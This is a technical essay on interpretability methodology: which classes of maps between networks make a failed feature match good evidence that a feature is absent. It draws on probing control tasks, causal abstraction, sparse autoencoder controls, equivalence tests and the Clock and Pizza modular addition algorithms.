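A map class is the set of transformations a researcher allows when she compares one network's activations with another's. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) calls one class stricter than another if the second contains every map in the first, plus others. Reordering the neurons is a special case of rotating the layer (if reflections count as rotations). A rotation is a special case of an invertible linear map, which is a special case of an invertible map that may be non-linear.

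Each class rests on an assumption about which differences between networks are meaningless. As *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) explains, allowing only reorderings treats the order of the neurons as arbitrary, while allowing rotations also treats the axes as arbitrary but preserves the distances between inputs. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) argues that comparing features coordinate by coordinate across models is ill-posed without an explicit alignment, because the next layer can absorb a rotation. This argument applies to the residual stream, but much less to neurons with an activation function.

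| Map class | What a success shows | What a failure shows | What it can find that is not there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same unit, in any order | One unit in B behaves like A's unit on the tested inputs | No single unit does | A unit for a different property that often occurs with the first |
| Rotation | The two layers line up after a rigid turn | The layers differ by more than a turn, for instance in how they compress features | Agreement that comes only from aligning the directions with the most variance |
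| General linear map | A weighted sum of B's neurons tracks A's unit | No weighted sum does, though B may store the feature in superposition | A property that is readable from B but that B never uses |
| Sparse decoding | A dictionary trained on B contains the feature | This dictionary lacks it, though another might not | A latent that is a product of the SAE |
| Non-linear map | B's activations contain enough information to work out the property | B has lost the information, or the map was too small or badly trained | Almost any property of the input |

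Sparse decoding is hard to place in this order. An SAE's encoder is non-linear, but researchers usually train it on B alone, so it can't adapt to A's feature. Its false matches come mainly from the size of its dictionary. In the extreme case, an SAE could learn one latent for every data point. A researcher who also added latents together, as she would to undo splitting, could then build a match for any property of those data points.

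Linear maps have a similar problem when data are scarce. Suppose A's unit is pure noise, B's layer has 512 neurons, and the researcher compares them on 1,000 inputs. The best single neuron will have a correlation of about 0.10 with the noise, but the best weighted sum of neurons will reach about 0.72, well above a threshold of 0.5. On new inputs, that correlation drops to around zero. Testing on new inputs removes chance matches, but it doesn't help if the map has learned to compute the property itself.

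### Probes that learn the property themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn on its own. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that label each word's part of speech, using 45 tags such as noun and verb. They also created a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. ELMo cannot have learned these random tags, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag.

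The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task is its selectivity.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one at the real task, but 21.6 points better at the invented control task. Hewitt and Liang tested the probes on new sentences, but this did not prevent the gain on the control task, because most of the words had also appeared in training. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help either. In a second comparison, where the real task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the control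 task than on the real one.

Memorisation can also distort comparisons. Linear probes were slightly more accurate at labelling parts of speech from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words may be easier to identify from the first layer. A probe for French could likewise succeed on A and fail on B only because A's activations make individual words easier to identify.

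Later papers have criticised the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" gets the same random tag whether it is a noun or a verb, so the task rewards memorisation and does not resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on the control task comes from the probe alone. The representation has to identify the word, so selectivity also depends on the representation and does not directly measure the false-match rate.

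A control is most useful if it tests for the shortcut a probe is likely to use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will work when patched in. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore assigns the same random label to all the states at a position. For French, the shortcut is recognising individual words, so a suitable control would be an invented property that is active on a random set of words, about as often as A's French unit. If a map predicts that property from B as well as it predicts French, the French match is weak evidence that B shares the feature.

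### Aligning any network with any algorithm

Researchers often use interventions to check whether a network relies on what a probe finds. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that interventions do not help if the map is unrestricted. They studied causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher picks a variable in the algorithm, such as "this text is French", and runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source. An invertible alignment map φ transforms the activations of a layer. She replaces some of the base's transformed coordinates with the source's, applies the inverse of φ, and lets the network finish:

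$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\varphi(h_{\text{base}}),\, \varphi(h_{\text{source}}))\big)$$

She then makes the same swap in the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the two outputs agree.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, some map makes this accuracy perfect for any algorithm that solves the task:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
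2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons to give each variable of the algorithm its own, in the right order, with at least one left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

By the second assumption, the activations still identify the input, so a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's variable from them and write it into one coordinate. After the swap, the inverse map must return activations that produce the algorithm's output, and by the third assumption such activations exist. Because the map computes the variable, the network only has to preserve the input and be able to produce every output. Since a feature can be a variable in such an algorithm, an unrestricted search would find a match in B for any feature.

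In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, the alignments succeeded even without the fifth assumption. One task was to predict who receives something. If a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, and Kristi then gives something away, the answer is Juana. Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million did not. With a non-linear map, the researchers could align the algorithm with models of all four sizes. The alignment was perfect when the models had random weights, and less accurate for the two small models after training. The largest model began to solve the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect alignment accuracy at every stage of its training.

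In a second task, a small network was given two pairs of vectors and had to determine whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Rotations found the algorithm's variables in the early layers but much less well in the third. With non-linear maps, this difference disappeared, and accuracy exceeded 80% even on networks with random weights.

The map for the first task failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Another algorithm for the vector task, which copies the first vector, stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the non-linear map was too small. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

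Restricting the search to linear maps avoids the worst of this problem. On the first task, rotations reached near-perfect accuracy only once the largest model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly tracked the model's own performance. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. But this too is a failure to find something, and researchers have mostly searched with linear tools.

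Linear maps can still find features that a network does not use, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show. Suppose one coordinate of a layer, *g*, is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. Another, *v*, controls the verb, which is singular if *v* is negative and plural if it is positive. All the subjects are singular, with *v* = −0.5. If the researcher rotates these axes by 45 degrees and swaps the coordinate (*g* + *v*)/√2, the verb coordinate becomes

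$$v' = v + \frac{g_{\text{source}} - g_{\text{base}}}{2}$$

Swapping from a feminine source into a masculine base raises *v* from −0.5 to 0.5, and the verb becomes plural. The map has connected two unrelated directions, so the network falsely appears to use gender to choose the verb's number.

Sutter and colleagues produced this effect in Pythia-1B with a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates, which worked better than rotations alone. An interpretability benchmark had proposed a "carry the one" variable for two-digit addition as a plausible feature, and the same method found it in Llama 3.1 8B. But removing the two directions the method found lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model might have compensated, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't use those directions. A match should therefore have to pass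 a removal test as well as an intervention test.

### Features without clear boundaries

Another objection is that the question "does B have this feature?" may not always have an answer. Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but doubts that a network's whole computation consists of such directions, each with a single meaning that people can understand.

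One of Smith's reasons is that concepts have no natural size. "Dog" might be one feature or a combination of breeds, and "greyhound" might be its own feature or a variation on "dog". If B's dictionary has a latent for each breed but none for dogs in general, a search for a "dog" latent fails, but it is unclear what B lacks. SAE latents have no canonical set, even within one network, as we would expect if he is right.

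He also argues that a network can know something without representing it in any one place, an idea he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program may prefer one move to another because it searched 200 moves ahead. Its preference is real, but the reasons for it may not be stored in any internal variable. If A recognises good moves with a dedicated feature and B finds them by search, B has no matching feature, even though both programs choose the same moves. The failed match is then correct, but it doesn't show that B cannot tell good moves from bad ones.

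The difficulty remains if features are defined as the basic steps of the network's algorithm. The forum post *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* points out that a network may not implement a single, clean algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that even the same pair of detailed and simplified models can be aligned in more than one way.

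This objection weakens claims of universality as much as claims of absence. If "dog" has no definite status as a latent in B, it makes no sense to claim that A and B share it as a latent. In the comments on his post, Smith says that defining features more vaguely, which he calls "a common move", could rescue the feature hypothesis, and that a vague hypothesis is hard to disprove. In a later review of the post, he writes that "is wrong" would have made a better title.

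However, most of his argument is about treating single directions as the natural units of a network. Even if B has no dedicated "dog" latent, a researcher can still test whether a linear rule on B's activations separates pictures of dogs from other pictures, using labels she chose beforehand.

### Fixing the limits before the search

Thobani and colleagues propose a way to choose a map class for comparing artificial networks with brains. They look for the strictest class that maps responses between known members of a population as accurately as possible, then use it to test a new candidate. They tried this on image networks that differed only in their random seed, where a good class should match the same layer across networks but still distinguish different layers.

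Pairing individual units did badly on both counts, because it missed much of the similarity between corresponding layers. Linear regression did better, and a linear map that also accounted for the activation function did best. This map predicted the same layer in another network almost as well as a seven-layer neural network did, while making different layers look less alike. In recordings from mice and humans, pairing individual units was again less accurate than linear regression. These comparisons involved whole layers and brain areas, so the best class of maps for individual features might differ.

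This pattern arises because a looser class of maps accepts every match that a stricter one accepts. With enough data to fit the maps, widening the class can therefore raise *s* and *f* but not lower them. A match found only after widening favours "shared" if *s* rises more than *f*. The table shows three nested classes with invented error rates. The last column gives the ratio in favour of "shared" when a class succeeds after the one above it has failed, which is the increase in *s* divided by the increase in *f*.

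| Map class | *s* | *f* | Ratio for a match | Ratio for a failure | Ratio for a match after the stricter class failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 1.4 | – |
| Linear | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| Non-linear | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 2.0 | 0.19 |

Searching with linear maps instead of single neurons makes a match somewhat weaker evidence that a feature is shared, but makes a failure to match much stronger evidence that it isn't. Widening the search further to non-linear maps weakens both kinds of evidence. If *s* and *f* both reached 1, every search would succeed, so a match would give no evidence that the feature is shared.

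The last column shows that widening the search does not make the claim of sharing unfalsifiable. If the neuron search fails and a linear map succeeds, the result still favours a shared feature by about 6 to 1. But if the linear map also fails and only the non-linear map succeeds, the result counts against sharing by about 5 to 1, because a shared feature would probably have matched earlier and the non-linear map produces a match for most unshared features too. Starting from even odds, this result would lower the probability that the feature is shared to 0.16.

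A researcher can therefore legitimately attribute a failed match to rotation or superposition only if she chose in advance which map classes to try and estimated *s* and *f* for each. If she keeps loosening the map until something matches, she cannot tell whether the match is evidence for or against universality.

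## What evidence would support a claim that a feature is absent

No single experiment can establish that network B lacks a feature, but several kinds of evidence together can make a strong case, because each rules out a different way the feature could have been missed. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, and each adds to the ones above it.

| Evidence | What it excludes |
|---|---|
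| 1. A statement of which kind of absence is claimed | Mistaking "no matching neuron" for "not represented" |
| 2. Positive controls with a measured recovery rate | A search that would have failed anyway |
| 3. Failure in every map class up to a stated limit | Rotation, splitting, a different layer, and superposition as far as the maps can undo it |
| 4. Probes on labelled data that succeed in A and stay at chance in B | A feature missing from the dictionary, or too few training examples |
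| 5. A confidence interval that excludes the smallest effect that would matter | A weak signal in a small sample |
| 6. Failure by B on inputs that require the feature | A usable feature in a form no probe can read |
| 7. Interventions on B | A faint trace of the feature that B relies on |
| 8. An account of what B does instead | A hidden feature behind B's behaviour |
| 9. The same result in several training runs | An accident of one run |

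### Stating the claim

The researcher who found no match in network B for her French neuron first has to say which kind of absence she means. At most, a sensitive search through B's neurons can show that no single neuron detects French, and linear probes can show that no linear function of B's activations does. She also needs evidence from B's behaviour to claim that B never computes whether a text is French.

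A claim that a feature is absent should include the limits of the search, such as "No linear rule fitted to 20,000 labelled sentences detects French at any of network B's 24 layers." Readers who suspect that B represents French non-linearly then know that the researcher has not tested for this.

### Positive controls

Suppose a researcher searches network B for a French feature that she thinks is equally likely to be present or absent. Her search has a false-match rate of 0.02, and she tests it on 100 features known to be shared. If it recovers 95 of them, failing to find the French feature raises the probability that it is absent from 0.5 to 0.95. If it recovers only 30, the same failure raises that probability to 0.58. A recovery rate of 30% is realistic, since the two Llama 3 8B dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose compared shared 30% of their latents.

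Recovering every feature in a small control doesn't show that a search is sensitive enough for a single failure to prove absence. If the search finds 20 out of 20 shared features, its estimated sensitivity is 1, but a search with sensitivity *s* finds all 20 with probability $s^{20}$, which is still 0.05 at *s* = 0.86. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the sensitivity is therefore 0.86, and at that value a failure raises the probability of absence from 0.5 to only 0.88. If the search finds 95 out of 100, the lower bound is 0.90 and the probability of absence rises to 0.91. Raising the bound to 0.95 with perfect recovery would take 59 features.

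Different controls measure different parts of a search's sensitivity, which is its chance of finding a feature that networks A and B share. Rotating B's activations by a known matrix produces a copy with the same features along different axes, so a search that cannot match B with this copy cannot handle rotation. Comparing two dictionaries trained on the same network shows how often splitting, merging and absorption cause misses. Planted features can test more parts of the sensitivity. A researcher could train A and B on extra data in which a made-up property determines the right answer, then search for that property. Even then, the researcher can't be certain that both networks represent the property, because they may learn the answers in different ways.

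The second dictionary needs enough training to be a fair control. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs trained with limited compute whose reconstructions seemed to have converged, although the similarity between their decoder vectors was still within 1.5% of what random dictionaries would give. A control that used such SAEs would estimate a sensitivity near zero because they were undertrained.

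A researcher must also not pick the control features from those the same search has already matched, because the measured sensitivity would then be close to 1 however many shared features the search misses.

Planted features may be easier to find than real ones. In the synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues, a TopK SAE recovered planted features almost perfectly when all were equally common, but in real networks some features are far rarer than others. Suppose her control gave a sensitivity of 0.99, but the true sensitivity for a feature as rare as hers was 0.40. With *f* = 0.02, a failure would seem to raise the probability of absence to 0.99 when it should raise it only to 0.62. Planted features should therefore be about as common and as strong as the feature in question. Recovery can also depend on a single setting. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026)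 summarises an experiment in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of known features with *k* = 20 but only 24.2% with *k* = 30. The survey cautions that this comparison does not measure the recovery of rare linguistic features.

### A control that is too easy

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) compared latents by the effect of removing them, using two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs on the same layer, took 128 latents from each, and paired every latent with its match in each of the other four SAEs, for a total of 2,560 pairs per setting.

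For each pair, Li subtracted the first latent's contribution from the activations, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the change in the output, δ. Removing the matched latent instead gave a second change, δ′. The pair passed if

$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} \le 0.25$$

where the sums run over a set of test images. Removing nothing in the second step would give a value of 1.

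As a positive control, Li reordered and rescaled the latents of an SAE without changing what each one contributes, and all 640 pairs passed. As a negative control, Li kept the decoder vectors but shuffled the encoders, so that the latents fired on the wrong inputs. None of the 640 pairs passed, although their decoder cosines were all exactly 1. Pairs from independently trained SAEs fell in between:

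| Layer | Pairs that pass | Pass rate when both cosines exceed 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 (half as many latents) | 70% | 89% |

The test has a sensitivity of 1 when measured on the copies, but only 0.12 to 0.70 when measured on independent SAEs. Both SAEs in a pair describe the same network, so a failure here cannot mean that the network lacks the feature. However, some latents may be artifacts of a single SAE, in which case the test is more sensitive to real features than these figures suggest. None of the 3,200 pairs with an SAE whose decoder vectors stayed random passed in any setting, so the false-match rate was close to zero. At the sensitivities measured on independent SAEs, a failure would therefore raise the probability of absence from 0.5 to between 0.53 and 0.77.

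Splitting explains few of the failures. Li also tried to reproduce each removal with up to eight latents of the second SAE, and then with a weighted sum of all its latents. Among pairs with at least one cosine of 0.7 or lower, the weighted sum passed in at most 11 cases per setting.

The usual threshold of 0.7 is too lenient for a test of this kind. If *c* is the cosine between the two decoder vectors, ρ the cosine between the two latents' activations across tokens, and *r* the ratio of their overall sizes, the same error measured at the edited layer is

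$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

With *r* = 1 and *c* = ρ = 0.7, this equals 1.02, so removing the matched latent is a slightly worse substitute than removing nothing. To pass at *r* = 1, the product *c*ρ must be at least 0.875. Li found that this calculation, which takes less compute than the full test, wrongly predicted the test's result for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. One wrong prediction persisted on new images, with an error of 0.18 at the edited layer and 0.45 at the output.

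An anonymous 2026 benchmark, which Gerasimov and colleagues describe, similarly evaluates methods for matching latents across seeds. It tests matches found by cosine similarity, optimal transport and other methods by ablating the latents and by substituting one for the other.

### Searching and probing up to a limit

The search should include every map class up to the limit the researcher set, in every layer and at every token position where B might store the feature. Searching more places also raises the chance of a false match. With 24 layers and two ways of reading the tokens, there are 48 searches. If each had an independent false-match rate of 0.02, the chance of at least one false match would be 62%. The researcher can avoid this by using half the data to choose the best layer and way of reading the tokens, then testing only that choice on the other half.

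To test whether network B lacks a French feature found in network A, a researcher can train the same kind of probe on both networks with increasing numbers of examples. She needs sentences labelled independently of A's unit, which may track something slightly different from French. Suppose the probe on A reaches 97% accuracy with 200 sentences, while the probe on B reaches 55% with 200, 70% with 2,000 and 85% with 20,000. Accuracy on B is still rising, so the poor result with 200 sentences reflected a lack of data. If it had stayed at 50% throughout, that would be much better evidence of absence, especially if the same kind of probe could detect German in B.

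A more restricted probe gives stronger evidence that a property is present when it succeeds, but it is also more likely to miss the property. Hewitt and Liang used their control tasks to choose such probes, for example by limiting the weight matrices of their part-of-speech probes to rank 10. Because a larger probe's failure is stronger evidence of absence, a researcher arguing for absence should report larger probes as well.

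In *Refit the Probe (2026)*, control probes trained on shuffled labels never did noticeably better than a baseline that used only the position in the sequence. On one task the baseline scored 24%, the control probes between 24.15% and 24.32%, and the real probes 100%. The paper also repeated one analysis with a non-linear probe. This probe recovered nothing more in the models where the linear probe had done poorly, so being limited to linear rules did not explain the failure.

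### Ruling out effects large enough to matter

A probe that scores at chance on a finite sample cannot show that the effect is exactly zero. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) recommends choosing the smallest effect of interest and testing whether the data exclude an effect that large or larger. The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) does this by comparing the result with an upper and a lower bound. At the 5% level, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the bounds.

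Suppose the researcher decides that a correlation below 0.2 between the probe's score and the French label would be too weak to matter, and she observes 0.05 on new sentences. With 100 independent sentences, the 90% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.21, so she cannot rule out a correlation large enough to matter. With 1,000 sentences, the interval narrows to about 0 to 0.10, which is enough to rule one out. Neither result differs significantly from zero, so an ordinary significance test would not distinguish them.

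*Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* warns that two one-sided tests (TOST) for correlations have the wrong error rates when the sample and the equivalence bounds are both small. Sentences from the same document are also not independent, so a researcher should resample whole documents to calculate the confidence interval.

Choosing the bound is the hard part because features have no standard for the smallest effect that matters. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example of such a standard for lower back pain, where patients start to report feeling "slightly better" when their pain falls by 9 mm on a 100 mm scale. For features, one option is to add noise to the French direction in A until A writes noticeably worse French, and to use the correlation that remains at that point as the bound. This assumes that B would need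 about as clear a signal as A does.

Even an easily detected feature can have a low correlation in text where it is rare, so she should set the bound on a sample with roughly equal numbers of French and non-French sentences.

### What B can and cannot do

If B had a usable French feature that no probe could read, the feature should still affect B's output. The researcher can test B on inputs where the right answer depends on recognising the language. For example, "pain" means "bread" in French, so a model that does not recognise French might continue a sentence about buying *pain* with something about an injury. If B makes such mistakes in French but handles similar ambiguities in German, this is evidence that it does not use a French feature on these inputs. B could still have the feature but lack the later steps needed to use it.

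Success on these sentences would not prove that B has A's feature. B might rely on accents in some sentences and on common words such as *est* and *dans* in others, without combining these clues into a single property. Two networks can also reach the same answers through different algorithms, and their earlier layers could differ even if their output probabilities were identical.

A researcher can test whether two networks use different clues to detect French by giving both of them French sentences that have no accents and few common words. If network A still recognises the sentences as French and network B does not, the two networks probably detect French differently.

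### Removing the feature from B

If a probe finds a trace of French in B, the researcher can remove it and see whether B's behaviour changes. The result depends on which direction she removes. Suppose *y* is 1 for French text and −1 for other text, each half of the time, and two of B's neurons are

$$h_1 = y + n, \qquad h_2 = n$$

where *n* is unrelated activity with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best probe subtracts the second neuron from the first, which gives *y* exactly. But removing the direction (1, −1) from the activations leaves *n* + *y*/2 in both neurons, and a new probe would still correlate with French at 0.71. The averages for French and other text differ along (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves only *n*. More generally, if two classes have the same average activation, no linear score can correlate with the label.

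After a researcher removes one direction that encodes a feature, network B may behave as before by using what is left of the feature. *Refit the Probe* makes this point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". The researcher should therefore train a new probe after each removal and continue until non-linear probes fail too.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found a similar gap between reading a property and changing it in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. It compared directions at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best probe direction changed the models' preference for true answers 21% to 64% as much as the difference between the class averages did. For sentiment, the two directions worked about equally well.

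An experiment that removes a feature also needs a control that removes something random of the same size. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, studied latents that a crosscoder attributed to a version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on mathematics. Removing these latents had no detectably more specific effect on the task than a random control of matched magnitude. They also ran a check that any test for exclusive features should at least pass. When they gave their crosscoders two identical sets of activations, none of the 12 labelled any latent as specific to one side.

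### Carrying A's feature into B

The researcher can also test whether A's French direction has an effect in B. Researchers call this steering: they add a vector to a model's activations to change what it writes. To carry a steering vector from A to B, they first fit a map on ordinary text,

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b$$

Adding a vector δ to A's activations then corresponds to adding *M*δ to B's. The offset *b* cancels because a steering vector is a difference between activations. Some studies include it anyway. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), for example, adds the offset to every steering vector it transfers from a small model to a larger one. This adds the same shift to all of them and could affect whether a transfer works.

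Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment between all six ordered pairs of their three models. The transferred probes achieved 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe, and the transferred steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of its own vector.

These twelve comparisons can serve as a positive control, because every receiving model had its own working direction for each concept. If success required the vector to keep at least 80% of its effect, two of the twelve transfers would pass. With *s* = 2/12 and *f* = 0.02, a failed transfer would raise the probability of absence only from 0.50 to 0.54. At a threshold of 50%, eleven would pass. These rates are rough because the comparisons share models. Part of the loss may come from the maps, which predicted activations less accurately on the concept texts than on neutral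 text.

In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), a vector carried from one model to another could make the second model answer in a chosen language. This worked well only for some languages, and tended to work better for more common ones. A failed transfer for a rare language may therefore mean that the map between the models was trained on too little text in that language. Vectors for following formatting instructions also transferred less well.

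A failed match is even weaker evidence that a feature is absent when the comparison uses no map between the models' activation spaces. *Features of SAEs are universal* reports that steering vectors copied directly between Pythia models with different seeds had the opposite of their intended effect. McCann recommends rotating the vectors first, but he only predicts that this would help.

A successful transfer is evidence against a feature's absence, but it can also happen for a trivial reason. A vector that directly raises the probability of French words would make model B write French even if B had no internal French feature. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits its map on the vectors that models use to score output tokens, and in most cases the transferred vectors had similar effects to the originals. Success with such a map may partly reflect shared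 output vocabulary.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses a better set of controls. It fits a rotation from model A to model B on some concepts and tests it on others whose words have different stems. It then compares each vector carried into B with B's own vector for the concept, a random direction, and a vector carried by a rotation fitted to shuffled pairs of concepts. For French, the comparison with B's own vector matters most. If B can be steered towards French along its own direction but not along the one carried from A, the map has failed. If no direction in B steers it towards French, the case for absence is stronger.

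### What B does instead, and in how many runs

The strongest evidence that a single network lacks a feature is an account of what it does instead. This gives researchers a claim that something exists, which they can test directly. Suppose they find that B chooses French words by checking for accents and a short list of common words. They should be able to use this account to predict which French sentences B gets wrong, and disabling these checks should remove B's remaining ability to write French. If B still writes good French afterwards, it has another mechanism, which may be the feature they were looking for.

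To claim that networks of B's kind lack the feature, researchers have to train several from different starting weights, because a finding about one network is weak evidence about another. Training more SAEs on the same B only improves the search within that network. A difference that recurs is not necessarily important, since Fujisawa and Kondo's latents reappeared across seeds but had no detectable effect on the task.

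If a test finds the feature in none of ten training runs, the true share of runs that have it could still be as high as 26%, because $(1-0.26)^{10}$ is about 0.05. That figure assumes the test never misses the feature. The limit is 27% if the test's sensitivity is 0.95, and 86% if it is 0.30. Ten failures to find the feature with an insensitive test are therefore compatible with most networks having it.

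## Two claimed differences examined: modular addition, and Transformers against Mamba

Researchers have worked out how small networks do modular addition and how Mamba, a type of language model without attention, completes repeated phrases, so claims that these networks differ from others do not have to rely on a failure to match features.

### Adding on a circle

Adding two numbers modulo 12 means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing by 12. For example, a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 o'clock ends at 1. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on modular addition works much like a clock face. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues named this method the Clock algorithm and described a second one, the Pizza algorithm, in networks of almost the same design. Their networks added numbers modulo *p* = 59.

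Both algorithms begin by placing each number *a* on a circle, at

$$E_a = (\cos wa, \; \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

The whole number *k*, called the frequency, determines how far apart consecutive numbers lie. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

The Clock algorithm adds the angles that represent *a* and *b*. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. These add up to 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. Computing the coordinates of the new angle requires multiplying the coordinates of the old ones, because cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. Attention can do this multiplication. The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score, or logit, of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest for the correct answer.

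The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2} \left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}, \; \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies inside the circle at 15 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, which is again the position of 1. Doubling an angle needs no multiplication of inputs, only absolute values, since |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*, and two ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value. The resulting logit is

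$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If *a* and *b* lie opposite each other, like 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre and has no direction, so the network has to use its other circles to compute the answer.

### Measurements that separate Clock from Pizza

Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with learned attention to one with constant attention, which averages its inputs. In the Pizza algorithm, the output depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so the same small change to either embedding has the same effect, whereas in the Clock algorithm the effects generally differ. Gradient symmetricity measures how similar the two effects are. Distance irrelevance measures how much of the variation in the correct answer's logit remains among input pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*. It should be low for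 Pizza.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With only one circle kept at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

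Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and learned attention in varying proportions to find out what determines which algorithm a network learns. Networks tended towards Pizza when attention was mostly constant and towards Clock when it was mostly learned, with a fairly sharp transition. The transition came at a higher share of learned attention in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers, which operate on whole vectors, more than it strengthens attention, whose weights are single numbers. Networks on both sides of the transition reached 100% validation accuracy, so comparing accuracy could not have distinguished the two algorithms.

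These two algorithms do not cover every network. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed their strict test for circles. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of those networks' algorithms for later work.

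The measurements can also be misleading. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, studied a constant-attention network that should use the Pizza algorithm. Yet the Clock formula fitted its logits better, with an *R*² of 0.98 against 0.86. They traced this to a weaker signal in the neurons at twice the main frequency, which adds a term proportional to

$$-\cos(w(a-b)) \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

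This term is largest and positive for the correct answer when *a* and *b* lie opposite each other, where Pizza fails. It also cancels much of the dependence on *a* − *b*. Since |cos(*x*/2)| is approximately 0.64 + 0.42 cos *x*, subtracting the right multiple of cos *x* leaves a nearly constant factor, as in the Clock formula. Zhong and colleagues had found the same term in a set of "accompanying" circles, but their test kept one circle at a time, which removes the term and probably explains why the Pizza formula fitted so well.

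A network that uses the Pizza algorithm can therefore produce Clock-like logits. To identify the algorithm, one has to look at how the network computes them, and Yip and colleagues did this for the step that doubles the angle. The neurons for one frequency respond most strongly at different angles φ, spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up their contributions approximates the integral

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi\right)\right] \cos(wc + 2\phi) \, d\phi = \frac{2}{3} \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

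Each neuron acts as one rectangle in an approximation of the area under the curve. In the main network, this approximation had an error of 3% to 5%. The same pattern appeared in most of the 150 additional networks trained with different seeds.

### Permutations: matrices or cosets

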